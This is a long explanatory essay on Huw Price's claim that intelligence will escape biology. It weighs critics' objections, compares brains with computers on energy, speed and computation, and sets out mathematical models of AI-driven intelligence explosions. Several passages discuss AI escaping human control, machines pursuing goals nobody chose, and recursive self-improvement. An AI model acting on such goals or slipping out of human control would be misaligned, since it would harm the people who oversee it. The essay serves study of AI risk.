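Price must also be using "control" in a narrow sense, to mean the ability to steer the environment towards a goal and to keep doing so when conditions change. Merely changing the environment doesn't require intelligence. About 2.5 billion years ago, cyanobacteria transformed the Earth's climate by adding oxygen to the air.

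His best-known illustration is about gorillas. Price and Tallinn used it in August 2012 in an article for The Conversation, *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?*. They wrote that gorillas are going extinct "not (on the whole)" because humans are hostile to them, but because humans control the environment in ways that harm them. Price repeated the comparison for the University of Cambridge without the qualification "on the whole", which was worth keeping because people also hunt gorillas for meat.

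The comparison shows that a species can lose its future to a more capable one that bears it no malice, but not that machines will become more capable than people. The two cases also differ, as Campanella (2024) points out in *AI Risk Management*, because the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by chance, whereas humans would be creating their rivals by design. Designers can at least try to choose their machines' goals, a chance the gorillas never had, although AI developers are also racing one another for market share.

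### Whether engineers can repeat what evolution did

Price had a more direct, two-part reply to those who thought machines could not reach the human level. In the "blow to the head", he pointed out that however biology produced human intelligence, it comes mostly from "the glop inside our skulls", which scientists can examine. If they understood it, they would know in principle how to produce intelligence artificially. He and Tallinn had earlier compared brains with birds. People who thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible had to explain how birds flew.

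Brains prove that matter can think and that a skull-sized container is large enough, but not that engineers will work out how to build a thinking machine. Price admits that the task may be beyond us for the foreseeable future. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, added that aeroplanes borrow some general principles from birds but fly differently, so machines may be able to match human abilities without copying the brain. If so, slow progress in brain science need not delay AI.

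The second part of the argument is the "blow from below". Price asks sceptics which stage in the evolution of intelligence they think AI could reach, such as that of our fish ancestors or the early mammals. Whichever stage they choose, they must say what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. Price has no idea what a plausible answer would be.

That is a serious challenge to anyone who accepts that an artificial mouse is possible but rules out an artificial human. It is a much weaker challenge to someone who thinks that every step is possible but that the later ones are extremely hard, because progress could stop for lack of resources even if no step is impossible. Machines also haven't gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. The successes that Price and Tallinn listed in 2012 included chess and financial trading, which no fish or early mammal could manage.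 Machines could therefore be far better than us at some tasks while still lacking an ability that evolved much earlier.

To answer the doubts that remained, Price asked whether his opponents would bet their grandchildren on being right. This question gives a reason for caution but no evidence about what machines will be able to do. A decade later, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defended the principle behind it, that the greater the possible damage, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and offered that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten our species.

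By that standard, even a weak argument for the third proposition would justify research into the danger. But the proposition is that technology is *likely* to get past the constraints, and comparing the stakes cannot show that it is.

### Henrich and the collective brain

Price's second proposition is the weakest of the three. He says that human intelligence has been essentially constant for thousands of years, and that people have recently become much better at controlling nature. If intelligence stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain the improvement.

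The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans dominate other species because they learn from one another across generations, and so accumulate tools, skills and ideas that no individual could have invented. He calls such a connected population a collective brain. In a sentence quoted in Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), he credits collective brains, "not the innate inventive power or creative abilities of individual brains", with our technologies and ecological success.

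Some evidence for this comes from comparing people with chimpanzees. Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, mentions a game called matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ, so both players benefit from being unpredictable. Chimpanzees can settle on the best strategy faster than humans do. One simple game is weak evidence of general ability, and Collins leaves open whether chimpanzees are our equals in raw brain power. Humans clearly excel at learning from others.

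Henrich also thinks that culture helped to build the brain. According to Harvard University's page for *The Secret of Our Success*, early innovations such as fire, cooking and projectile weapons drove the expansion of our brains. In *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), Henrich told Harvard Magazine that genetic and cultural evolution have been entwined for more than a million years. Price allowed in brackets that cultural inheritance "may well play a role too" in forming the mountain, and if Henrich is right, that role was central.

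The individual brain still matters. Chimpanzees that live beside humans do not take up human science. In a TED talk whose transcript is on Amara, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that everything humans have achieved depends on some "relatively minor changes that made the human mind". That is compatible with Henrich's view if the crucial changes let people learn from each other so well. Price could repair his proposition by saying that humans owe their success to a brain that can take part in a collective brain.

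Under the repaired argument, a machine as clever as one person but cut off from human knowledge would be about as powerful as a castaway. But today's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they begin with much of what earlier generations worked out. According to Henrich, the power of a collective brain depends partly on how many people are in it and how well they are connected. Developers can run many copies of a program and connect them to each other.

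If such systems also make discoveries that other machines and people can build on, they will have joined the process that, in Henrich's view, made humans dominant. No single machine would have to be more intelligent than a person. Henrich's account therefore undermines Price's explanation of human success but makes Price's conclusion easier to reach. It also suggests that intelligence began to escape biology long ago, when people first stored knowledge in writing, although until recently only human brains could use that knowledge.

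Machines can't inherit everything in this way, because much practical skill never gets written down. Henrich explains that people also copy wasteful habits from those with high status, and a system that learns from human writing may pick up the same mistakes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from much the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the important property is power, the ability to modify one's environment, which is almost exactly Price's test. They reason that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, so humans' extra power must come from knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They expect AI to surpass human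 performance by a wide margin in relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Their own example of chess shows where this could fail. They accept that in a team of a human and a chess program, the human can hardly do better than defer to the program. The program then supplies all the skill, and calling it a tool gives the human no more influence over the moves. Their conclusion holds as long as most important work is unlike chess. That depends on how far AI improves, and the long history of human tool use is not enough to settle it.

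Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether humans have had a success that needs explaining. Cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years or more without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old and already faces dangers of its own making. Price was thinking of dominance rather than survival, and he himself noted that our success may be our undoing. But Klotz traces the danger to general intelligence itself, so even a well-behaved AGI would inherit it, and an escape from biology might not last long.

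### Whether the machines would still be part of biology

In *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a discussion of Price's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the word "escape". The reader argued that machine intelligence will be biological because biology covers anything that undergoes cumulative evolution, which includes Google but not rocks or stars. Another reader answered that people don't normally use the word "biology" this way, and that Price didn't either.

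The astrobiologist Sara Walker has a fuller version of the first reader's view. In *AI Is Life*, she defines life as everything that can come into existence only through evolution and selection. She uses "alive" more narrowly, for things actively carrying out that process, so a dead cat is life but isn't alive. Her definition of life also includes pencils and satellites, and it places ChatGPT and ravens in the same lineage, which goes back about 3.8 billion years.

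Under Walker's definition, nothing intelligent can ever leave biology, so Price's sentence is false, but what he predicted could still happen. He was talking about constraints such as having to pass through a birth canal and needing food, which don't apply to a satellite. One can restate his claim without the disputed word by saying that intelligence will come to exist in things that are not made of nerve tissue and do not grow or reproduce as animals do.

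One of Price's constraints was evolution, which had to work by mutation and selection from whatever already existed. Selection also shapes AI, since developers keep the systems that do well and drop the rest. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), compares this to domestication, because people with foresight decide which systems to reproduce and can favour docile ones, as animal breeders do. He reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

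In such an ecosystem, the systems best at surviving and spreading would become the most common, whatever their makers had intended. Intelligence would no longer depend on nerve tissue, but it would again be subject to natural selection. In this respect, intelligence that humans continue to design would be further from biology than intelligence that escapes their control.

### Whether thinking needs a living body

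Other critics hold that intelligence cannot leave biology at all, because it depends on having a body. The milder version of this view is that a mind has to learn by moving about and acting on things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell whose headline is that the big leap in AI will come with robots that "experience the world like a child". If so, engineers need to build better robots, which could take a long time, but a robot's body is no more biological than a computer is.

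The stronger view is that the body must be alive. An animal has to eat, avoid injury and keep itself alive, so things matter to it, and its thinking serves those needs. On this view, a machine has nothing to lose and only processes symbols for people who do. Someone who holds this view can answer Price's blow from below by saying that even a bacterium has the basic ingredient of intelligence that machines lack, so machines have not begun to approach intelligence.

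Price can still ask what the machine can do. If competent action in an unfamiliar world requires a living body, machines without one will keep failing at it, and observers can check whether they do. If machines succeed, the objection no longer establishes a limit on their power, though they may still feel nothing. In the Templeton interview, Price compared such machines to corporations, which make decisions without being conscious. The comparison is imperfect because corporations are full of living people who care about the results.

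### Replaced, extended or changed

If machines could be powerful and feel nothing, it matters a great deal whether they would exist alongside people or replace them. Price left this open in 2013, writing that it is not clear who "we" would be after intelligence escaped biology. We might be ordinary humans in a world where machines had taken control, human minds with non-biological extensions, or something posthuman that thought of itself as descended from humans.

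Price returned to the question in the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview, where he distinguished several things that people might mean by extinction. In the bleakest case, humanity ends and nothing succeeds it. In another, no purely biological humans remain, because everyone has access to technology that enhances their minds. In a third, human biology ends, but machines with the qualities we value in people carry on as our metaphorical children. Price thought that all of these were possible, and that a person might reasonably worry about all, some or none of them. He was not troubled by devices that connect brains to computers, which he saw as a continuation of how people have long enhanced themselves.

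In *Artificial intelligence: can scientists stop negative outcomes?*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson says that AI "just makes us smarter" and that it is wrong to see it as alien. She prefers to think of it as an extension of humanity. That view fits systems whose purpose people decide, but it fits badly if machines come to pursue goals that nobody chose, as in the furniture factory.

How one judges these outcomes also depends on whether one accepts the second proposition, that our intelligence is more or less who we are. *Zero Gravity*, an essay in the Australian magazine Arena, argues that the real danger is the view of human beings as "no different in kind from informational systems", rather than any rise of the machines. Someone who agrees will not regard a machine as our heir, however intelligent it is.

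Price and Vold argue that even success would bring large changes. Humans treat each other and other creatures badly, so a powerful machine would have to be morally better than we are to be safe. But such a machine might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group, and we could end up living in "a well-curated moral zoo". They contrast this with nuclear weapons, where avoiding disaster means life goes on as before.

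In *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, Price wrote that our grandchildren, or theirs, are likely to live in a different era, "perhaps more Machinocene than Anthropocene". (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity is transforming the Earth.) The essay, which The Long and Short republished as *We need the best of human intelligence*, also takes up the cosmic theme that was missing in 2013. Price credits Rees with the observation that our choices this century might affect the galaxy at large, and adds that the future of intelligence in the cosmos might depend on what people do now. He does not explain how machines would spread beyond the Earth. Unlike human travellers, they would need no air or food on the journey, but they would still need someone to build the ships.

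## Measurements of brains and computers

Scientists have measured most of the biological limits on Price's list, and engineers know the corresponding figures for computers. Measuring how much those limits have constrained human intelligence is much harder.

### Neurons and their energy supply

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes the same counting method, applied to carnivores. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei floating in liquid, and shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They then count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope and use a stain to find what fraction belongs to neurons.

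Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that four brains are too few for such a precise figure. The data from 2009 show only that the average probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Brain weight did not predict the number of neurons in these women. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had about 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had about 63 billion. These uncertainties hardly affect comparisons with computers, where the unknowns run to factors of a thousand or more, but they are a reason not to judge intelligence by skull size.

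In 1945, Kety and Schmidt found a way to measure how much glucose a living person's brain takes up. According to *Brain glucose metabolism during hypoglycemia in type 1 diabetes*, they took blood from an artery and from the jugular vein, and multiplied the difference in glucose by the rate of blood flow through the brain. The same method works for oxygen. *Synapses* puts an adult brain's oxygen use at about 49 millilitres a minute. The body gets roughly 20 kilojoules from each litre of oxygen, so the brain uses about 16 watts. Other estimates are a little higher. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 415 kilocalories a day, or 23% of what an average adult burns.

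That agrees with the usual figure of 20 watts, which comes to 1.73 million joules, or about 410 kilocalories, a day. Price's figure of 1,000 kilocalories a day would mean a brain running at 48 watts and using more than half of the body's energy.

The true figure is still high for an organ that makes up 2% of the body. The brain takes about 8% of the body's energy in mice and 13% in monkeys, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*. *The restless brain* reports that a demanding task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. Food therefore limits the size of an animal's brain much more than how hard the animal can use it.

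*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* makes it possible to estimate how much energy a larger brain would need. If each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species, the 16 billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex use about 249 kilocalories a day, and doubling their number would add another 249, roughly the energy in a chocolate bar. Someone near a supermarket could easily get that much extra food, but a forager might not have found it every day, especially in bad seasons. The need for energy could therefore have kept brains small for most of human evolution.

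### The birth canal and the mother's metabolism

Price's example of the birth canal comes from an explanation of why human babies are so helpless. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued in 1960 that walking upright favoured a narrow pelvis just as natural selection was enlarging the brain, so mothers had to give birth early, before the baby's head grew too big. He called this conflict the obstetrical dilemma.

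Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012). A pregnant woman can sustain only about twice her normal resting rate of energy use, and the fetus's needs keep rising. In their view, birth comes at about the point when the fetus would need more energy than its mother can supply. They calculated that a birth canal about three centimetres wider would fit a baby whose brain was as developed as a newborn chimpanzee's, and they saw little evidence that wider hips would make walking harder. Anna Warrener and colleagues later tested this by measuring people as they walked and ran, and found that those with wider hips did not use more energy.

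Defenders of the older view reply that the pelvis must also support the organs above it. They point out that obstructed labour still kills many women, which would be strange if evolution could have widened the birth canal without any disadvantage. Both limits may have mattered, and the evidence does not yet show which was tighter.

Either way, the limit applies directly only to the newborn's brain. A baby's brain weighs about 400 grams and grows to about 1,400, so most of the growth happens after birth. The greater difficulty then is feeding the brain, which takes about 75% of a newborn's calories. Easier childbirth would therefore not necessarily make people much more intelligent.

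### Whether human intelligence has stood still

Price also says that human intelligence has been essentially constant for many thousands of years. Intelligence tests did not exist for most of that time, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from skulls and DNA.

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed almost a thousand skulls and fossils and concluded that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people who could draw on the knowledge of a large group needed less brain tissue. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data the following year and found no shrinkage over the past 30,000 years. They objected that a large share of the skulls were recent, which left few from the period of the supposed change. DeSilva's team has since maintained that brains did shrink, whatever the date. Even if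 they are right, Goriely's figures suggest that a smaller brain need not have fewer neurons.

The DNA evidence points to change in the other direction. A Harvard team led by Ali Akbari and David Reich compared the genomes of more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with those of living people. The team reported in 2024 that natural selection had altered hundreds of places in the genome, and that variants associated today with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling had become more common.

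This does not establish that people became cleverer. Each variant has a tiny effect, and the links between variants and test scores were found in people living in modern industrial societies. As the team acknowledged, nobody knows which traits the variants affected in the past, or why those traits helped people survive. The trend can also reverse. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that variants associated with longer schooling became slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990.

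Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes cannot change that fast, so the rise must come from schooling, health and other conditions of life. "Essentially constant" is therefore too strong. Price needs only the weaker claim that the biology of the brain changes slowly compared with technology, and the DNA evidence supports that, since even the selection that Akbari and Reich detected took thousands of years.

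### Signal speed and ten bits per second

Hermann von Helmholtz first measured the speed of a nerve signal in the mid-nineteenth century. He stimulated a frog's nerve at two points, one farther from the muscle, and divided the distance between them by the difference in how long the muscle took to twitch. The result was a little under 30 metres per second. The fastest human nerve fibres, which have a thick fatty coating, reach about 100 metres per second.

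A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second covers 10 centimetres, most of the width of a brain, in one millisecond. Light covers 300 kilometres in the same time, or 200 kilometres in a glass fibre, which slows it by about a third. The parts of a machine could therefore be in different cities and still exchange messages as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

In animals, signals take longer to cross a bigger brain, but evolution has partly offset this delay. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their electrical rhythms kept almost the same timing, perhaps because a small number of thick, fast fibres made up for the extra distance.

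Thought can be slow even when the signals that carry it are fast. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people use about 10 bits of information per second when they act. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

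People process information slowly even when finger speed isn't the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who took in the whole arrangement in 5.5 seconds absorbed 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. The eye, by contrast, has about 6 million cone cells, each able to transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second, almost all of which the brain discards.

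The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the rate enormously. Jiang adds that the figure measures choices that affect the outcome of a task. Deciding to turn one face of a Rubik's cube takes only a few bits, while the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the complicated movement. People might also have a faster stream of inner thought that never shows in their behaviour, and Jiang considers its size an open question.

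With those reservations, a shortage of neurons can hardly be what makes people slow, because a single neuron in the cerebral cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. Storage seems just as plentiful. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, at up to 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

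Thinking about one thing at a time seems to be what holds people back. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although a player who could follow a thousand lines at once would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may be a legacy of the earliest nervous systems, which steered animals towards food and had to choose only one path at a time. If so, the historical starting point, which Price lists among his constraints, may limit human thought more than the birth canal or the energy supply does, and a larger brain with the same organisation might be no faster.

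### How much computation a brain performs

Another way to compare brains with computers is to ask how powerful a computer must be to do everything a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts on this question for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers.

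Carlsmith put most weight on counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he took the average neuron to fire between once every ten seconds and once a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations to calculate the effect of each signal, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought simple models of when neurons fire and how they learn would probably fit within the same range.

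As a check, Carlsmith started from programs that do part of the brain's work. An image-recognition program that classified ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needed roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he called some of the scaling numbers "very made-up". He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ was needed.

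The estimate describes how much computing power would be enough, and someone may later find a way to use far less. Carlsmith compared it to studying an old steel bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough to build a new one.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, give a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and calculate that the brain runs at 79% of the maximum energy efficiency that physics allows. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and scaled the results up to 86 billion neurons. In one of their main examples the neurons fire 167 times a second, whereas Carlsmith's average is at most about once a second, so the model may greatly overstate how active a real brain is. The 79% also depends on how many bits each operation erases, because physics sets a minimum energy for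 erasing a bit. Carlsmith's upper limit for an ideal 20-watt computer ranges from about 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, depending on how many bits each operation is assumed to erase.

The uncertainty matters for the common claim that brains are vastly more efficient than chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. How it compares with a 20-watt brain depends almost entirely on how much computation one thinks a brain performs:

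| Assumed computation of the brain (FLOP/s) | Which does more computation per watt |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | The chip, by a factor of about 3 |
| 10¹⁵ | The brain, by a factor of about 35 |
| 10¹⁷ | The brain, by a factor of about 3,500 |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | The brain, by a factor of about 220,000 |

The brain is probably more efficient than computers, but its lead could be modest. Chips waste much of their energy moving numbers around. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. The brain largely avoids this waste because the synapses that store what it has learned also process its signals.

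### Exact copies and shared learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers machines' other advantages more important than their speed. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) and in a lecture at Cambridge the following year, he contrasted digital computation with what he calls "mortal computation", in which the knowledge dies with the hardware. A digital neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. The same weights give the same behaviour on any suitable computer, so the knowledge survives when the hardware breaks. Human computation is mortal because a person's connection strengths suit only that person's neurons.

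Digital copies can also learn together. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change, then all of them adopt the average of the changes, so each benefits from what the others have seen. People have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it. If a network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, a complete set of changes comes to 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at 13 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure, would need about 39,000 years to recite them. The comparison exaggerates the gap because many of those bits carry nothing useful, but even if only one in a thousand mattered, reciting those would take about 39 years.

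Developers use this kind of sharing mainly during training, when thousands of chips work on one model. Once a model is in use, its weights usually stay fixed, and separate copies pass on what they find by writing it down, as people do. The advantage is therefore mostly limited to training. Hinton also stressed the energy this sharing requires, because transistors must use enough power to produce reliable ones and zeros. He thought that less exact hardware could use far less.

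Engineers can also change one part of a digital system, test the result, and undo the change if it made things worse. In evolution, by contrast, every intermediate animal had to survive. But nobody knows what most of the weights in a large network do, so engineers mostly change its general design, data or training, and cannot yet edit individual skills at will.

Unlike a brain, a machine does not have to fit inside a skull. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) reports that the company xAI had assembled 200,000 AI chips in a single system called Colossus by March 2025.

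### Electricity, text and factories

Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 15 million brains. Leaving biology has so far meant exchanging one set of limits for another.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity consumption. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, most of it for purposes other than AI. The world's eight billion human brains use about 160 gigawatts. The agency expected data centres' electricity use to more than double by 2030.

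*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) argued that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. To illustrate how much power computers use, it cited Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which drew 21 megawatts, about as much as a million brains. But Frontier performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, Frontier matched about 1,700 brains, using about 12 kilowatts for each. A machine that matched one brain at that power would be expensive to run, but ordinary power stations could supply a great many. The paper's argument works only if a superintelligence needs vastly more computation than Carlsmith's range suggests.

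Machines are furthest behind brains in how much text they need to learn from. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that such models process. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, which a person reading four words a second, day and night, would need more than 200,000 years to read. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that, helped by their other senses and by whatever evolution built into their brains. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, so developers cannot keep multiplying their training text for long, and they already add text written by other models.

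Chips also depend on some of the most complicated factories ever built. In March 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, which covers six chip factories and several other facilities. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A brain needs no factory, because it grows from a single cell in the mother's body. The birth canal does not limit the size of a machine, but the number of machines can grow only as fast as people build factories and power stations, unless machines take over that work too.

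### Hardware without the right software

None of these figures measures intelligence. A faster computer runs a bad program sooner but does not improve its answers, so it does not follow that machines will excel at any task people now perform "simply because their computing power doubles every two years", as Zheng and Meister write. By their method of counting, a program that wrote fifty words of English a second would produce about 250 bits per second, twenty-five times as many as the typist, regardless of the quality of the text.

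In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his own report, Carlsmith warned that creating the right software might be extremely difficult even with a computer that could in principle run it. In machine learning, that software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the result. Training one image-recognition network in his report took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ needed to classify a picture.

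The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, four times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Nobody had a program that would have let it do an ordinary office job, so computing power alone was not enough to match the intellectual work a person can do. Language models have since learned to do parts of such jobs, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than Fugaku.

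## Mathematical models of machines that improve machines

Later writers put Good's argument into equations, so it is now possible to work out which assumptions lead to which kind of growth.

### When feedback speeds growth up

Many of the models come down to a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures how capable AI systems are, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains.

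If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the rate at which it rises, so A doubles at regular intervals. This is exponential growth, like money earning compound interest. If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. A would then reach infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls this singular growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

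The value of r depends on how research works. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the simple version that Ord sets out, the central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ measures the gain from adding researchers, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

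Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many of them the available computers can run. If C is the computing power set aside for research, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient allows twice as many automated researchers to run on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular whenever λ is greater than β.

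If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3. Each doubling of A doubles the number of automated researchers, which alone would raise the growth rate by 62%. Ideas also become harder to find, which cuts that higher rate by 24%, for a net increase of 23%. If the first doubling takes a year, A grows a thousandfold in 4.7 years and reaches infinity eight months later.

If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas now outweighs the effect of extra researchers, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. A never reaches infinity, but it still grows a thousandfold in about twenty years. Diminishing returns can therefore rule out a singularity without preventing a great deal of progress.

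Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made from the history of three subfields of AI. The central estimates of λ divided by β ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues calculated that, if nothing else got in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had already argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. (Forethought is the research organisation where Davidson works.)

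These estimates are fragile. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1. The average value of λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. It should less than double the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

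A further problem is that A measures the quantity of labour, not intelligence. Ord points out that the model describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same kind of researcher becomes cheaper and more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If numbers cannot make up for talent, a model that only counts researchers overstates what copies can achieve but also omits what a more talented machine could add.

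### Solomonoff's infinity point and a three-month floor

Twenty years after Good's paper, the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the work of the world's computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years. If artificial scientists doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years. As computing became cheaper, it would be possible to add more artificial scientists, who would reduce the cost further.

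In his equations, the time it takes for the community to become infinite depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, enough machines to match all the human computer scientists, it would take 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth it would take 21.5 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff did not expect infinite growth. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down, and that "infinity is a bit high". For the 11-year case, he forecast growth of at least a hundredfold.

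Ord gives a simpler version of the example. Automated researchers run on the computers they improve, and take two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed becomes infinite.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. That is realistic for software, since Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. The first four doublings take as long as before, so after 3.75 years the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on every doubling takes three months, so speed grows sixteenfold a year. At four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast, and a year later they are 512 times as fast.

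The floor on how long each round takes removes the singularity, but if the floor is short, growth can still be far faster than anything in the history of computing. If a round takes at least a year, as seems likely when each one needs a new generation of chips, growth settles at a doubling every year. With a floor of one month, it would be about 4,000-fold a year.

### Generation time

Ord calls the duration of one round of improvement the "generation time", a term that biologists and nuclear physicists use for populations, epidemics and chain reactions. His main result is that singular growth requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough.

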